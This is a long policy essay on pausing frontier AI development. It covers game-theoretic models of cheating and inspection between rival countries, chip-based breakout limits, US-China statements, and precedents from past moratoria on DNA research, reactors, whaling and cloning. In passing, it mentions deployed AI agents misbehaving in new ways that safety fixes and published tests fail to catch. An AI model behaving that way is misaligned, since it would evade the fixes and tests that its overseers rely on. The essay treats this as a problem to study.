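The danger from existing models would exist with or without a pause. It counts against pausing only if newer models would have reduced it, either by being better aligned than the models they replaced or by helping to find and fix weaknesses in software. That is possible, but newer models would also bring new dangers.

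The rules of a pause could make existing models harder to fix. The agents in Chen and colleagues' experiment reduced failures by training the models further. A ban on all training of frontier models would prohibit this, so governments would probably want to exempt safety training. A company could abuse the exemption by making its models more capable and calling it safety work. Inspectors could look for new abilities by testing models before and after the training, as Chen and colleagues did to look for lost ones.

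### How to tell whether the time is being used

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their AI research is done by AI systems, how well people oversee their agents, and how they divide their compute. During a pause, the compute figures would show whether chips had moved from capability research to safety. If companies were still using most of their chips to look for better algorithms, the pause would mainly be building up an overhang.

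Outsiders would need to check that figure but have not yet managed to. METR's assessment was meant to cover Anthropic's split between capabilities and safety, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this part midway, before METR had reached any conclusion.

More compute for safety doesn't guarantee better results. A stronger sign of progress would be fixes that work on tests the model wasn't trained to pass and that last through further training on other tasks. Chen and colleagues have shown that fixes can work on such tests, but have not tested whether they last through extensive further training. If scores rose only on published tests while agents kept misbehaving in new ways in real use, the extra time would probably be wasted.

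Another sign would be whether researchers can predict failures. Chen and colleagues suggest training an AI to forecast the failures of one generation of models from what was known about the previous one. Researchers could test this during a pause without training a new frontier model, by using only information from before an existing model's release and comparing the forecast with what went wrong afterwards. If the forecasts still missed most of the serious failures after a year, researchers would have little reason to trust them for the first model after the pause.

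Researchers should also get faster at turning a newly discovered failure into a reliable test, because automated researchers can only work on what somebody can measure. Governments should choose such targets before a pause begins, because if there are many tests to choose from afterwards, companies that want to resume training and those who oppose it can each pick the results that support their case.

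## Whether rivals would keep to a halt, and what enforcement would cost

Extra time is useful only if everyone stops. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, did not sign the 2023 letter because he thought a pause needed the whole world, including China, and he asked who would have monitored it. Worldwide participation and monitoring both get harder the longer a pause lasts. Chips keep improving and accumulating while frontier training is paused, so a country that starts cheating in the third year can get ahead faster than one that starts in the first month.

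### How long a cheater would need

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks how long a pause could hold, having earlier worked out when one should start. In his example, one country leads and a follower is six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means picking up methods that the leader has developed. Diffusion closes about a tenth of the gap each month and supplies 81% of the follower's progress at first. If the leader stops, the follower soon has little left to copy and has to rely on its own slower research, so it needs 12 months to make up a six-month lead. If its research speed stayed constant, the time would be

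(1/δ) × ln(1 + δ*G*/*a*)

where *G* is the gap in capability, δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and *a* is the speed of the follower's own research.

The leader can therefore stop alone for up to a year before the follower overtakes it. In Gan's simulation, which uses the AI Futures Project's pessimistic estimates, such a pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 29%. If the leader alone slows down instead of stopping, the risk can rise. A rule that makes researchers work with an older model, similar to Amodei's waiting period, reduces the danger from the leader's own systems but raises the total risk to 87%, because the follower catches up just when the systems are most dangerous.

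Two countries that pause together can pause for longer than one country acting alone. A joint two-year pause lowers the risk to 7% if the first country to build AI that surpasses top experts can then prevent a catastrophe in the other. Without that assumption, the risk is 79%, compared with 99% if the countries race.

During a joint pause, neither country appears to advance and the gap between them stays the same, but the follower becomes able to close it faster. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that four times the compute doubles the speed of research, so *a* doubles every year. After 24 months, a follower that began to cheat would need 5.74 months to reach the leader's frozen frontier. The leader's response window, the time it has to notice and act, would have shrunk by more than half.

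### What each country gains by cheating

Gan then gives each country a payoff for every outcome:

| What a country does | What its rival does | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 2.5 |
| Secretly advances | Keeps pausing | 3.2 |
| Advances | Advances | 1.0 |
| Keeps pausing | Secretly advances | 0.6 |

These payoffs come from assuming that survival is worth 1 and control of the technology another 4, which the countries split evenly unless only one advances. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. When both pause, for example, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5.

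A country that could cheat safely would do so, because its payoff would be 3.2 instead of the 2.5 it gets from keeping to the halt. If inspectors catch it in time, its rival restarts and both are back in the race, with a payoff of 1.0 each. A 32% chance of getting caught is enough to deter cheating, because the expected payoff from cheating is then 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5. That requirement is surprisingly low, but a country reckless enough to cheat anyway would succeed about two times in three.

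Inspectors need that 32% chance within the response window, so a shorter window requires more monitoring. Neither country will pay more for monitoring than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing. At the price Gan assumes, the required monitoring costs more than that once the window falls below 6.9 months, which happens at month 18.9.

The table shows how quickly the burden grows. Gan gives the figures up to month 24, and the later ones come from applying his equations to a longer pause.

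| Months into the pause | Months a cheating follower needs | Average time in which inspectors must find a secret programme | Payoff from cooperating, after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 31 months | 1.6 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 22 months | 1.3 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 15 months | 0.7 |
| 36 | 3.5 | 9 months | −0.4 |
| 48 | 2.0 | 5 months | −2.6 |
| 60 | 1.1 | 3 months | −6.9 |

Cooperation is worthwhile only while the last column is above 1.0, the payoff from racing. Plan A would hold AI at the top-expert level for sixty months, but on these figures cooperation would stop being worthwhile with more than three years left.

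Cooperation would last longer if both countries also did the same amount of safety research and let inspectors verify it, because the pause would be safer and cheating less attractive by comparison. Gan estimates that this would extend cooperation to month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend it to month 31.8, so near the end of his three-year pause that the planned restart would come before a cheater could catch up. For cooperation to last until Plan A's restart, monitoring would have to cost about a sixth of what he assumes. Cooperation would end sooner, at month 10.9, if the leader needed two months to restart its own programme, and it would never begin if monitoring cost twice as much.

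Gan calls all these inputs illustrative and says that no evidence guides the values he puts on survival and control. The dates therefore deserve much less confidence than the mechanism. He also assumes that overtaking the leader is itself decisive. In his simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the paused leader, but the leader restarts as planned and still reaches the top-expert level first. If all that mattered were reaching that level first, the follower would gain nothing by cheating.

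The cheater in the example is also unusually well equipped, because it secretly runs its whole normal research programme on a growing stock of chips. Under Plan A, inspectors would count the chips, so a cheater would have only the few they missed. The AI Futures Project thinks such a cheater would take more than a decade to become dangerous. Much of the difference between the two estimates comes from how many chips a cheater can use. A country could still expel the inspectors and use all its chips. Its rival would know at once, but by the fifth year the rival might have only about a month to respond.

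The window is also shorter between countries that are more alike. A follower with as much compute as the leader, but still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months even at the start. Deterring that follower would take 2.7 times as much monitoring, and at Gan's price for monitoring, the two countries would never agree to a pause.

### Choosing the time first and the limit second

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran was meant to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb, so that other governments would have time to react. A proposal from September 2026 would use the same idea, known as breakout time, to set the limits of an AI pause. Governments would decide how long a cheater should need to reach dangerous capabilities, then restrict models and chips until a skilled, well-funded team would need that long. Dangerous capabilities would mean full recursive self-improvement or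 the ability to carry out an attack with biological weapons.

The proposed target is two to three years, well above the 6.9 months in Gan's example. The extra time may be needed because nobody can forecast AI progress precisely, and an estimated three years might turn out to be one year.

Regulators could adjust the limits on how capable a model anyone may keep and how many chips anyone may own. A stronger model with a given number of chips might leave about as much time to respond as a weaker model with twice as many. If a leaked method made training 20% more efficient, or if hardware improved, regulators would have to tighten one limit or the other. These adjustments are meant to preserve the response time, which would gradually shrink under fixed limits.

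Lowering the limit could mean destroying existing models, and the proposal suggests deleting the weights of GPT-6 and Anthropic's most capable models. This is much more drastic than letting people keep what they have, and it would gain only about half a year, because the best openly published models were six to eight months behind and cannot be recalled. By the proposal's estimate, full recursive self-improvement is one to two years away at current speed, so deletion would extend that to roughly one and a half to two and a half years. Any further delay would have to come from restricting chips. Each government would also have to trust that the other had kept no copies.

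The machines that print the most advanced chips are easier to track than the centrifuge parts used to enrich uranium. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes them, and it produces only about 60 a year, at $200 million to $400 million each. But AI progress is less predictable than uranium enrichment, because each AI model helps researchers build the next, while enriching the first half of the material for a bomb does not speed up the second half. A long breakout time also gives other governments longer to react if one leaves the agreement, but it gives no government a reason to stay.

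### When stopping is in a country's own interest

Gan finds that mutual racing remains an equilibrium however good the monitoring is, which means that neither country can do better by changing only its own choice. A country that expects its rival to cheat gets 0.6 if it pauses, or 1.0 if inspectors raise the alarm in time for it to restart. If it races from the beginning, it is sure of 1.0. The same is true for the rival, so each is right to race if it expects the other to. John Strand, who runs a security company, made a similar point about the calls of September 2026, telling the technology site TechRadar that slowing down works only if people "believe the other guy is going to slow down too".

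Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that countries may still want to stop for selfish reasons. (Two of them, including Anthony Aguirre, work with the Future of Life Institute, which organised the call for a prohibition.) In their game, two states compete to build superintelligence, and each decides whether to race or pause. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a rival who wins safely is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. In a catastrophe, both states lose *C*, which can be greater than 1. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it does, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. A state that pauses and still wins does so safely.

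Pausing is the better reply to a rival that also pauses when

*C* ≥ *W*/(1 − *s*) × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × *Q* − 1

and the better reply to a rival that races when

*C* ≥ *sW*/(1 − *s*) × (e^*B* − 1) × *Q* − 1

where

- *s* is the chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe, here 85%;
- *Q* is the rival's chance of winning if both make the same choice;
- *B* is the advantage from racing, equal to (1 − *s*)/σ;
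- σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence.

The table gives the thresholds for some of the cases that Roussel and colleagues consider. The last two rows describe the same contest, one from each side.

| Case | Pause if the rival pauses, when *C* is above | Pause even if the rival races, when *C* is above |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly matched, winner takes all, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
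| Same, but more uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Same as the first row, but *W* = 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| A leader with an 88% chance of winning | Any value | 1.4 |
| Its rival, with a 12% chance | 3.6 | 16.4 |

In the first row, two evenly matched states both race if a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If it is more than 8.9 times as bad, both pause whatever each expects the other to do. Between those values, each wants to do what the other does, so the outcome depends on trust. A worse outcome is possible when one state is far ahead. If *C* is between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses out of fear while the laggard races, hoping to overtake it.

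A threshold of 1.6 does not seem high if the catastrophe is human extinction, but Gan's example falls far below it. The example assigns a value of 0 to a catastrophe, 1 to surviving without control, and 5 to surviving with full control. A country gains 4 by winning control and loses only 1 if everyone dies instead of living under its rival's control, so *C* is 0.25. The two papers reach different conclusions about the temptation to cheat largely because the governments in Gan's example care much more about control than about survival.

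Raising the value of survival in Gan's formulas, with control still worth 4, shows that fear does not help steadily:

| Value of survival | Is cheating tempting? | Would the rival restart in response? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 3 | Yes | Yes | Monitoring can deter cheating |
| 3 to 8 | Yes | No | Monitoring cannot deter it |
| Above 8 | No | No | Neither country wants to cheat |

In the middle row, a country that discovers cheating would rather stay paused than join a race that might kill everyone, and the cheater knows it. Gan finds the same problem when he replaces his mild risk estimates with the AI Futures Project's figures. For the first six months, no amount of monitoring can deter cheating, because a race would be too dangerous for the leader to threaten credibly. The pause can hold from about month 6 to month 10, once safety research has made a race more survivable.

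The game in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* gives a more hopeful result partly because it has a single round, so neither state can break a promise later. It also assumes that a state that pauses runs no risk of building a dangerous system by mistake. If both states pause, one of them still ends up with a safe superintelligence. This describes a successful halt well, but it is of little use for judging a permanent ban, under which neither state would ever receive the payoff for winning.

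Roussel and colleagues argue that *C*, as governments perceive it, is rising. They cite the 2023 letter, a poll in which 61% of Americans thought AI threatened humanity, the international summits, and the new government safety institutes. These are good evidence that people have become more worried, but they do not show how a president would weigh that worry against losing to a rival.

### What Washington and Beijing said

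In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments both had to answer the question in public. In his first essay, published on 12 September, Amodei argued that a global slowdown would need China's cooperation. He also warned that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger and asked Washington not to sell China advanced chips or chipmaking equipment.

President Trump dismissed the idea the next day. He said that the United States was ahead and that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). This is close to the reasoning of a state in the winner-takes-all game that puts a low value on *C*. Trump blamed "very negative forces" for the growing opposition to AI, and Kahn (2026), in *Push for AI regulation mounts*, reports that he also lashed out at Anthropic.

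Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied on 14 September that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" served nobody's interest, and called for open and inclusive development, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) notes that Amodei had also wanted a crackdown on chip smuggling and on China's use of data centres abroad.

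Guo was answering a plan that would slow everyone down while keeping China behind, so his reply doesn't show that Beijing would refuse a more equal one. Castillo and Chan mention that the head of China's Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system to manage AI security risks, but no Chinese official offered to stop training.

Chip controls complicate any agreement because they make a pause easier to enforce but may also make the follower less willing to accept one. In Gan's model, cutting the follower's research speed by a quarter lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5, and an agreement is impossible at the price he assumes if the follower has as much compute as the leader. But if the leader could expect a 60% share of control instead of half, the follower would gain less from the agreement, and cooperation would last only to month 2.9.

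The tone had softened by the end of the month. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington on 24 and 25 September but reached no binding agreement on AI. Trump wanted to leave regulation "exactly where it is", while Xi said AI should remain under human control (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). The two governments did agree to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). CBS News describes it as a safety channel (2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). In early October, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Washington would propose a system for warning each other about AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*).

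A warning system would not limit anyone's training, but it would give the two governments some practice in telling each other about accidents. They are still far from letting inspectors into data centres. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought that slowing the race could be harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War. The United States has also done little to inspect its own companies. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the White House Accord lets the companies define the scope of their own oversight, which would probably not reassure a foreign government.

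### Surveillance and the length of a halt

At the New York Times' DealBook Summit on 18 November 2026, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs. According to *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026), he used to prefer narrow technical rules, but said that the companies had blocked them for years and that "a more blunt intervention" was now necessary. Under his proposal, companies could still sell access to existing models and train narrow ones such as AlphaFold. They would use the pause to make their models more reliable, close security holes and help protect critical infrastructure. Hendrycks thought the midterm elections had shown how strongly voters felt, and that politicians in Washington could now discuss a pause openly.

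Max Hodak, a co-founder of Neuralink who now runs Science Corporation, said on the same panel that enforcing a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state".

Which of them is right depends mostly on how long the pause lasts. Suppose a frontier run takes 100,000 chips today and that better algorithms reduce the number by two-thirds each year, the rate Scher and colleagues assume. At the 2025 price of an H100, the chips for an equally capable model would then cost:

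| Years into the halt | Chips needed | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | $3 billion |
| 2 | 11,000 | $350 million |
| 5 | 410 | $13 million |
| 8 | 15 | $480,000 |
| 10 | 2 | $50,000 |

Hodak's warning is exaggerated for a two-year pause but fairly plausible for a ten-year halt. For the first two years, inspectors would have to watch only organisations that can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on chips. They could visit large buildings that use a great deal of electricity, which would be intrusive for the owners but far short of a surveillance state. By the eighth year, a developer would need no more than the 16 chips that Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep without inspection. By the tenth, a small business could afford the necessary chips.

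Governments could slow this down by restricting research, but then they would have to watch people as well as buildings. The interviews that Scher and colleagues propose are less intrusive than searching homes for graphics cards, but they still give officials a reason to monitor what scientists read, write and say to each other. A government might use that monitoring for other purposes.

### Military exemptions and concentrated power

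Armed forces would probably ask for an exemption, and even a small one could badly weaken an agreement. If four times the compute only doubles the speed of research, as Gan assumes, then a country that exempts a quarter of its chips keeps half of its research speed, and one that exempts 4% keeps a fifth. Inspectors would therefore have to cover nearly all chips, including those at the sites governments are least willing to open.

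Gan's estimate of the cost of monitoring counts only the resources that inspectors use, not the security risk of being inspected. He cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. An inspector who can confirm that a military data centre is idle may also learn where it is and how to destroy it. If governments took this risk into account, cooperation would end earlier than month 18.9.

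A halt with a military exemption would also change who has power inside a country. The state could keep developing AI while preventing companies, universities and political opponents from doing so. The inspection agency would know where all the advanced chips were and could decide which projects went ahead. Courts and parliaments could supervise the agency, but they would depend on it for much of the technical evidence. This is a more specific version of what Belrose feared in 2023, and it could happen even if the agency's staff all meant well.

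Letting the race continue also risks concentrating power, since the first company or government to control a superintelligence might have more power than any inspector. Supporters of a halt can fairly say they would accept a smaller concentration of power to prevent a larger one. This argument is strongest if the halt is short and inspectors only have to watch large data centres.

A permanent ban requires the same powers for as long as it lasts, and those powers would have to grow. If there is a constant 1% chance each year that a government turns the enforcement system against its own citizens, the chance that this happens at least once is about 2% over a two-year pause, 26% over thirty years, and 63% over a century. The yearly chance would probably rise, because inspectors who began by visiting a few hundred data centres would eventually need access to ordinary offices and homes.

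## How past moratoria ended

A two-year pause that lasted thirty years would be a much harsher policy than the one people had agreed to. Many opponents of a pause expect it to continue well past its planned end. They point out that governments and scientists have stopped risky work before, and that some of it has never restarted.

### How a pause could outlast its purpose

Matthew Barnett, who raised this worry in the 2023 debate, saw a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end would delay advanced AI by more than ten years. He described three routes to that outcome. Governments might write an indefinite ban into law, as many have for human cloning. They might extend a pause that they had meant to be temporary, as Germany did with nuclear power in 2011. Or they might keep AI legal but regulate it so strictly that hardly anyone can build it. His example of the last was American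 nuclear power, which has barely grown since 1990 although companies may still build reactors. (Two that were finished in Georgia in 2023 and 2024 came seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate.)

He thought an AI pause would be extended by default. If the main fear is that an AI will hide its intentions, nobody can prove a new system is safe, perhaps for decades. Overhang would give a nervous government another reason not to restart, though a weaker one if the government could raise the limits gradually.

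A planner who kept to Bostrom's formula for the best launch date would end the pause on time, but Bostrom describes two reasons why real people might not. One is that people care far more about the present than about the future. Suppose launching superintelligence brings an immediate danger that people count as a loss of 60 and later benefits worth 100. Years in advance, launching looks clearly worthwhile. On the day itself, people who give everything later only half weight compare a loss of 60 with a gain of 50 and decide to wait a year. Launching next year still looks good to them, so they sincerely reschedule it, and a year later they postpone it again.

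Postponement could also become endless without anyone being inconsistent. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, a delay of a few decades suits them, and when it ends, another few decades would suit their successors. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent this, but he is more worried when a single dominant developer or an international body controls the date.

He also worries that a mass movement against AI might stigmatize the very idea of superintelligence. He thinks a moratorium that came from such a movement would be less likely to end on time than one that officials adopted for practical reasons. This is awkward for supporters of a pause, since governments may not act without public pressure.

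These concerns lead Bostrom to rank three kinds of pause by how easily they could become permanent. He considers a pause by a leading company that uses its lead to work on safety the least likely to become permanent, a moratorium by one government more likely, and an international prohibition the most likely.

People can worry that a moratorium will become permanent and still want one. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked experts about a ban until 2040 on creating computer systems with subjective experience. Experts raised the risk that the ban would become permanent, yet only 8 of the 65 who answered thought it would be bad overall. However, they were told to ignore whether the ban could be enforced.

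### The biologists who stopped for a conference

In July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer et al., 1974) asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The second would join DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. Most laboratories did this work in *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut, so an altered strain might spread. The eleven signatories, who included several leaders of the field, acknowledged that they were acting on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk".

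The scientists who called for a moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments wanted the work to wait until the hazards were better understood or could be adequately contained, and they proposed an international meeting in early 1975. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that everyone observed the moratorium, despite protests. About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and decided, though not unanimously, to resume the experiments under strict rules. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in July 1976.

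When the scientists decided to resume, they still didn't know how dangerous the experiments were, so they relied on containment. For each type of experiment, the guidelines specified laboratory precautions, ranging from ordinary good practice to airlocks and showers, and bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the lab. In one weakened strain, only about one bacterium in 100 million was expected to survive. The guidelines could be amended as people gained experience, and within a few years researchers found that the dangers were minimal.

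Biologists lost very little during the Asilomar moratorium. They kept their jobs and laboratories, had other experiments to do, and took part in the decision to restart. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites the moratorium as evidence that careful controls need not sacrifice progress, since decades of research followed without a documented public health incident. But the record would look the same if the experiments had been harmless from the beginning. Scher and colleagues use Asilomar to argue that scientists may accept research prohibitions voluntarily. The example is fair, but the biologists gave up certain experiments for some months, whereas the draft agreement would have many AI researchers give up their main line of work, possibly for decades.

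### One kind of research, paused twice

In October 2014, the U.S. Government (2014) stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading between them through the air. These experiments are a type of gain-of-function research, which increases a pathogen's abilities. The pause would end when the government adopted a new policy, after receiving advice from a biosecurity board and a scientific conference. Officials allowed six months for the advice and three for writing the policy, and hoped to finish in under a year.

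The US pause on funding gain-of-function research lasted three years and two months. According to CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*, the advisory board completed its recommendations in June 2016, after 20 months. The policy took another 18 months, during which the presidency changed hands. The recommendations took about three times as long as planned, and the policy six times as long. On 19 December 2017, NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* replaced the pause with a special review of each risky proposal.

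Paul Duprex, a microbiologist at Boston University, told CIDRAP that colleagues' work had been in limbo and that they had spent much time justifying it. But some researchers were ready to restart immediately. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group in Wisconsin had been studying how mutations help bird flu viruses copy themselves in mammalian cells, using a method that didn't require live viruses. When the pause ended, the group planned to propose testing the same mutations in live viruses.

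In May 2025, the White House's executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* led to another, broader suspension of what it calls "dangerous gain-of-function research". NIH stopped taking applications two days after the order was signed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. This suspension, too, was to last until there was a new policy, but the law firm Lathrop GPM already wrote in *Trump Executive Order Restricts Funding for Dangerous Gain of Function Research* that the order "effectively ends" federal funding.

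U.S. officials had 120 days to write a policy on high-risk life sciences research and took more than 14 months. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal money for research that could seriously harm society by, for example, making a pathogen spread more easily or helping it evade the immune system. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls this the first "explicit prohibition" on such work. Projects that only might have such results can go ahead if an independent board approves them, but their funding stays suspended until agencies have set up the reviews. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) counts 40 projects still suspended, about half of them on tuberculosis. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign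 collaboration* reports the American Society for Microbiology's objection that the policy would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Privately funded laboratories may continue such research for now.

Both pauses were to last until the government adopted a new policy, and it did so both times. The first policy let the research resume, and the second banned much of it. An exit condition of this kind guarantees a decision, but people who accept a pause because of that condition may not like what the government decides.

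Covid-19 and a bitter dispute about whether the virus had escaped from a laboratory came between the two pauses. Officials described the research as both useful and risky in 2014, but by 2025 the official name for the work they wanted to stop included the word "dangerous". This change fits Bostrom's worry about stigma well, though supporters of the ban would say people had simply become more aware of the danger.

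### German reactors

In March 2011, days after the Fukushima accident in Japan, Chancellor Angela Merkel's government ordered Germany's seven oldest nuclear reactors to shut down for three months of safety checks. An eighth was already idle. None of the eight restarted. That summer, parliament voted by a large majority to close those eight permanently and the other nine by the end of 2022.

Germany's three-month nuclear moratorium after Fukushima is a less clear case of a short pause becoming permanent than it looks, because Germany had already decided in 2002 to abandon nuclear power. Only a few months before Fukushima, Merkel's government had extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years, against strong opposition, and the moratorium suspended that extension. The pause gave an opportunity to a large anti-nuclear movement that had been waiting for decades. In a country without such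 a movement, it might well have ended on time.

Germany's nuclear closures were difficult to reverse, even in an energy crisis. When Russia cut gas deliveries in 2022 and electricity prices soared, three reactors were still running. The government extended their operation by only three and a half months, until April 2023. Parliament could have changed the law in weeks, but the companies had spent a decade preparing to close the reactors. They had ordered no new fuel, which takes a year or more to arrive, many experienced workers had arranged to retire, and major safety reviews were overdue. The government had also agreed to pay the companies about €2.4 billion for lost output and wasted investment. Once crews began dismantling the reactors, parliament could no longer restore them by changing the law.

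### Whales

In 1982, members of the International Whaling Commission voted to set all catch limits for commercial whaling to zero from the 1985–86 season, because hunters had severely depleted many species. They promised to assess the results and consider new limits by 1990. Raising a limit takes three-quarters of the votes, so just over a quarter of the members can keep the ban in place.

At its members' request, the Commission's scientists developed a cautious method for calculating how many whales people could safely catch. The Commission accepted the method in 1994 but has never used it to set a commercial limit. Members could not agree on how to inspect the hunt, and by then many opposed commercial whaling even where whales were plentiful. The chairman of the scientific committee had resigned in 1993 in frustration at the delay. In 2018 a majority of members declared that commercial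 whaling was no longer necessary.

The whaling moratorium is the closest precedent for what opponents of an AI pause fear. Scientists largely solved the technical problem that had justified the moratorium, but by then many governments had found a different reason to keep it. Even if those governments were right about whales, a similar shift would be a problem for an AI company that had been promised a review.

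The ban on commercial whaling never covered every country. Norway formally objected to it and resumed commercial whaling in 1993, Iceland resumed in 2006, and Japan left the International Whaling Commission and resumed in 2019. Japan could restart immediately because it had kept ships and crews at work for three decades under an exemption for scientific research, which critics considered disguised commercial whaling. Most other whaling countries had lost their fleets and crews, and few people there wanted them back because cheaper products had long ago replaced whale oil.

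### Cloning and edited embryos

In 1997, the year scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep, California banned the cloning of human beings for five years. Legislators made the ban permanent in 2002, just before it would have expired. Israel passed a five-year ban in 1999 and has renewed it more than once. The Israeli ban also covers some genetic changes that children would inherit. Dozens of other countries banned human cloning with no end date.

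Heritable genome editing means altering the DNA of an embryo, sperm or egg so that the resulting child can pass the change on. Since December 2015, the US Congress has forbidden the Food and Drug Administration to consider applications to try it. The ban is part of a yearly budget law and would lapse without renewal, but Congress has kept renewing it. No binding worldwide moratorium exists. In 2019, after a Chinese researcher announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, a group of scientists and ethicists proposed a worldwide moratorium and suggested that it might last five years. In 2025, three scientific and industry bodies asked for a ten-year moratorium.

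The organisers of a 2015 international summit on gene editing said that clinical use should wait until researchers had resolved the safety problems and there was broad societal consensus. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence sets nearly the same two conditions for lifting its proposed prohibition. More than a decade after the summit, neither condition has been met for edited embryos, and nobody has settled how to measure societal consensus. This is probably more worrying than the German case for anyone who wants the AI prohibition to be liftable.

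The restrictions on human cloning and heritable gene editing did not cause either field to lose much expertise, because researchers could continue with closely related work. They still clone animals, and doctors now treat sickle-cell disease with gene edits that patients do not pass on to their children. The restrictions have instead lasted because the procedures are still unsafe, few parents need them when they can test embryos, and many people object to them on principle.

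### Which halts ended

None of these fields had investors as eager to resume as the AI companies would be. Oil drilling is a better test of commercial pressure. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 workers in April 2010 and caused an enormous spill, the US Interior Department ordered a six-month moratorium on new deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico. Oil companies sued, politicians from the Gulf states complained about lost jobs, and a few rigs left for other countries. The department lifted the moratorium in October, several weeks early, but didn't approve the first new well under the stricter rules until the following February.

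| What stopped | Planned end | What happened | Who could lift it | What the field lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA experiments, 1974 | After a conference in early 1975 | Resumed under rules agreed in 1975 and 1976 | The scientists, then NIH | Some months on certain experiments |
| US funding for gain-of-function research, 2014 | Within a year | Resumed after 3 years and 2 months | The US government | Time on stalled projects |
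| The same research, more broadly defined, 2025 | When a new policy was ready | Much of it banned from federal funding in 2026 | The US government | Funding for about 40 projects so far |
| Eight German reactors, 2011 | After three months | Closed permanently | Parliament | Reactors, staff and billions of euros |
| Commercial whaling, 1982 vote | Review by 1990 | Still banned | Three-quarters of voting members | Most countries' fleets and crews |
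| Human cloning in California, 1997 | After five years | Banned permanently in 2002 | State legislature | Little, as related work continued |
| US trials of heritable genome editing, 2015 | After one year | Renewed repeatedly | Congress | Little, as related work continued |
| Deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico, 2010 | After six months | Lifted early | Interior Department | Months of drilling and a few rigs |

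The debate over the three halts that ended was mostly about accidents. Scientists or officials could point to precautions against them, and the people who wanted to resume had a strong voice in the decision. In most of the halts that did not end, many people had come to object to the activity itself, and the rest of the public could manage without it.

Bostrom's ranking doesn't fit these cases very well. The recombinant DNA moratorium was worldwide and ended quickly, while Germany closed its reactors permanently even though neighboring France kept running dozens. The DNA moratorium was voluntary, though, and Bostrom was thinking of a prohibition with inspectors. The whaling moratorium, the only international ban among the eight, has lasted four decades. Expiry dates helped end bans less than one might expect, since California and Congress each acted to keep a ban that would otherwise have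 expired.

AI has features of both groups. Companies that have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres would press hard to resume, much as the oil companies did, and governments would worry about falling behind. But many people already dislike AI for reasons that better safety would not remove, such as job losses. Commercial pressure may also fade during a long halt. By 2022 the German power companies had stopped fighting to keep their reactors, because they had built their plans around closing them. A two-year AI pause therefore seems likely to face strong pressure to end, perhaps too soon. After fifteen years, the companies that wanted to resume might have found other business or gone bankrupt.

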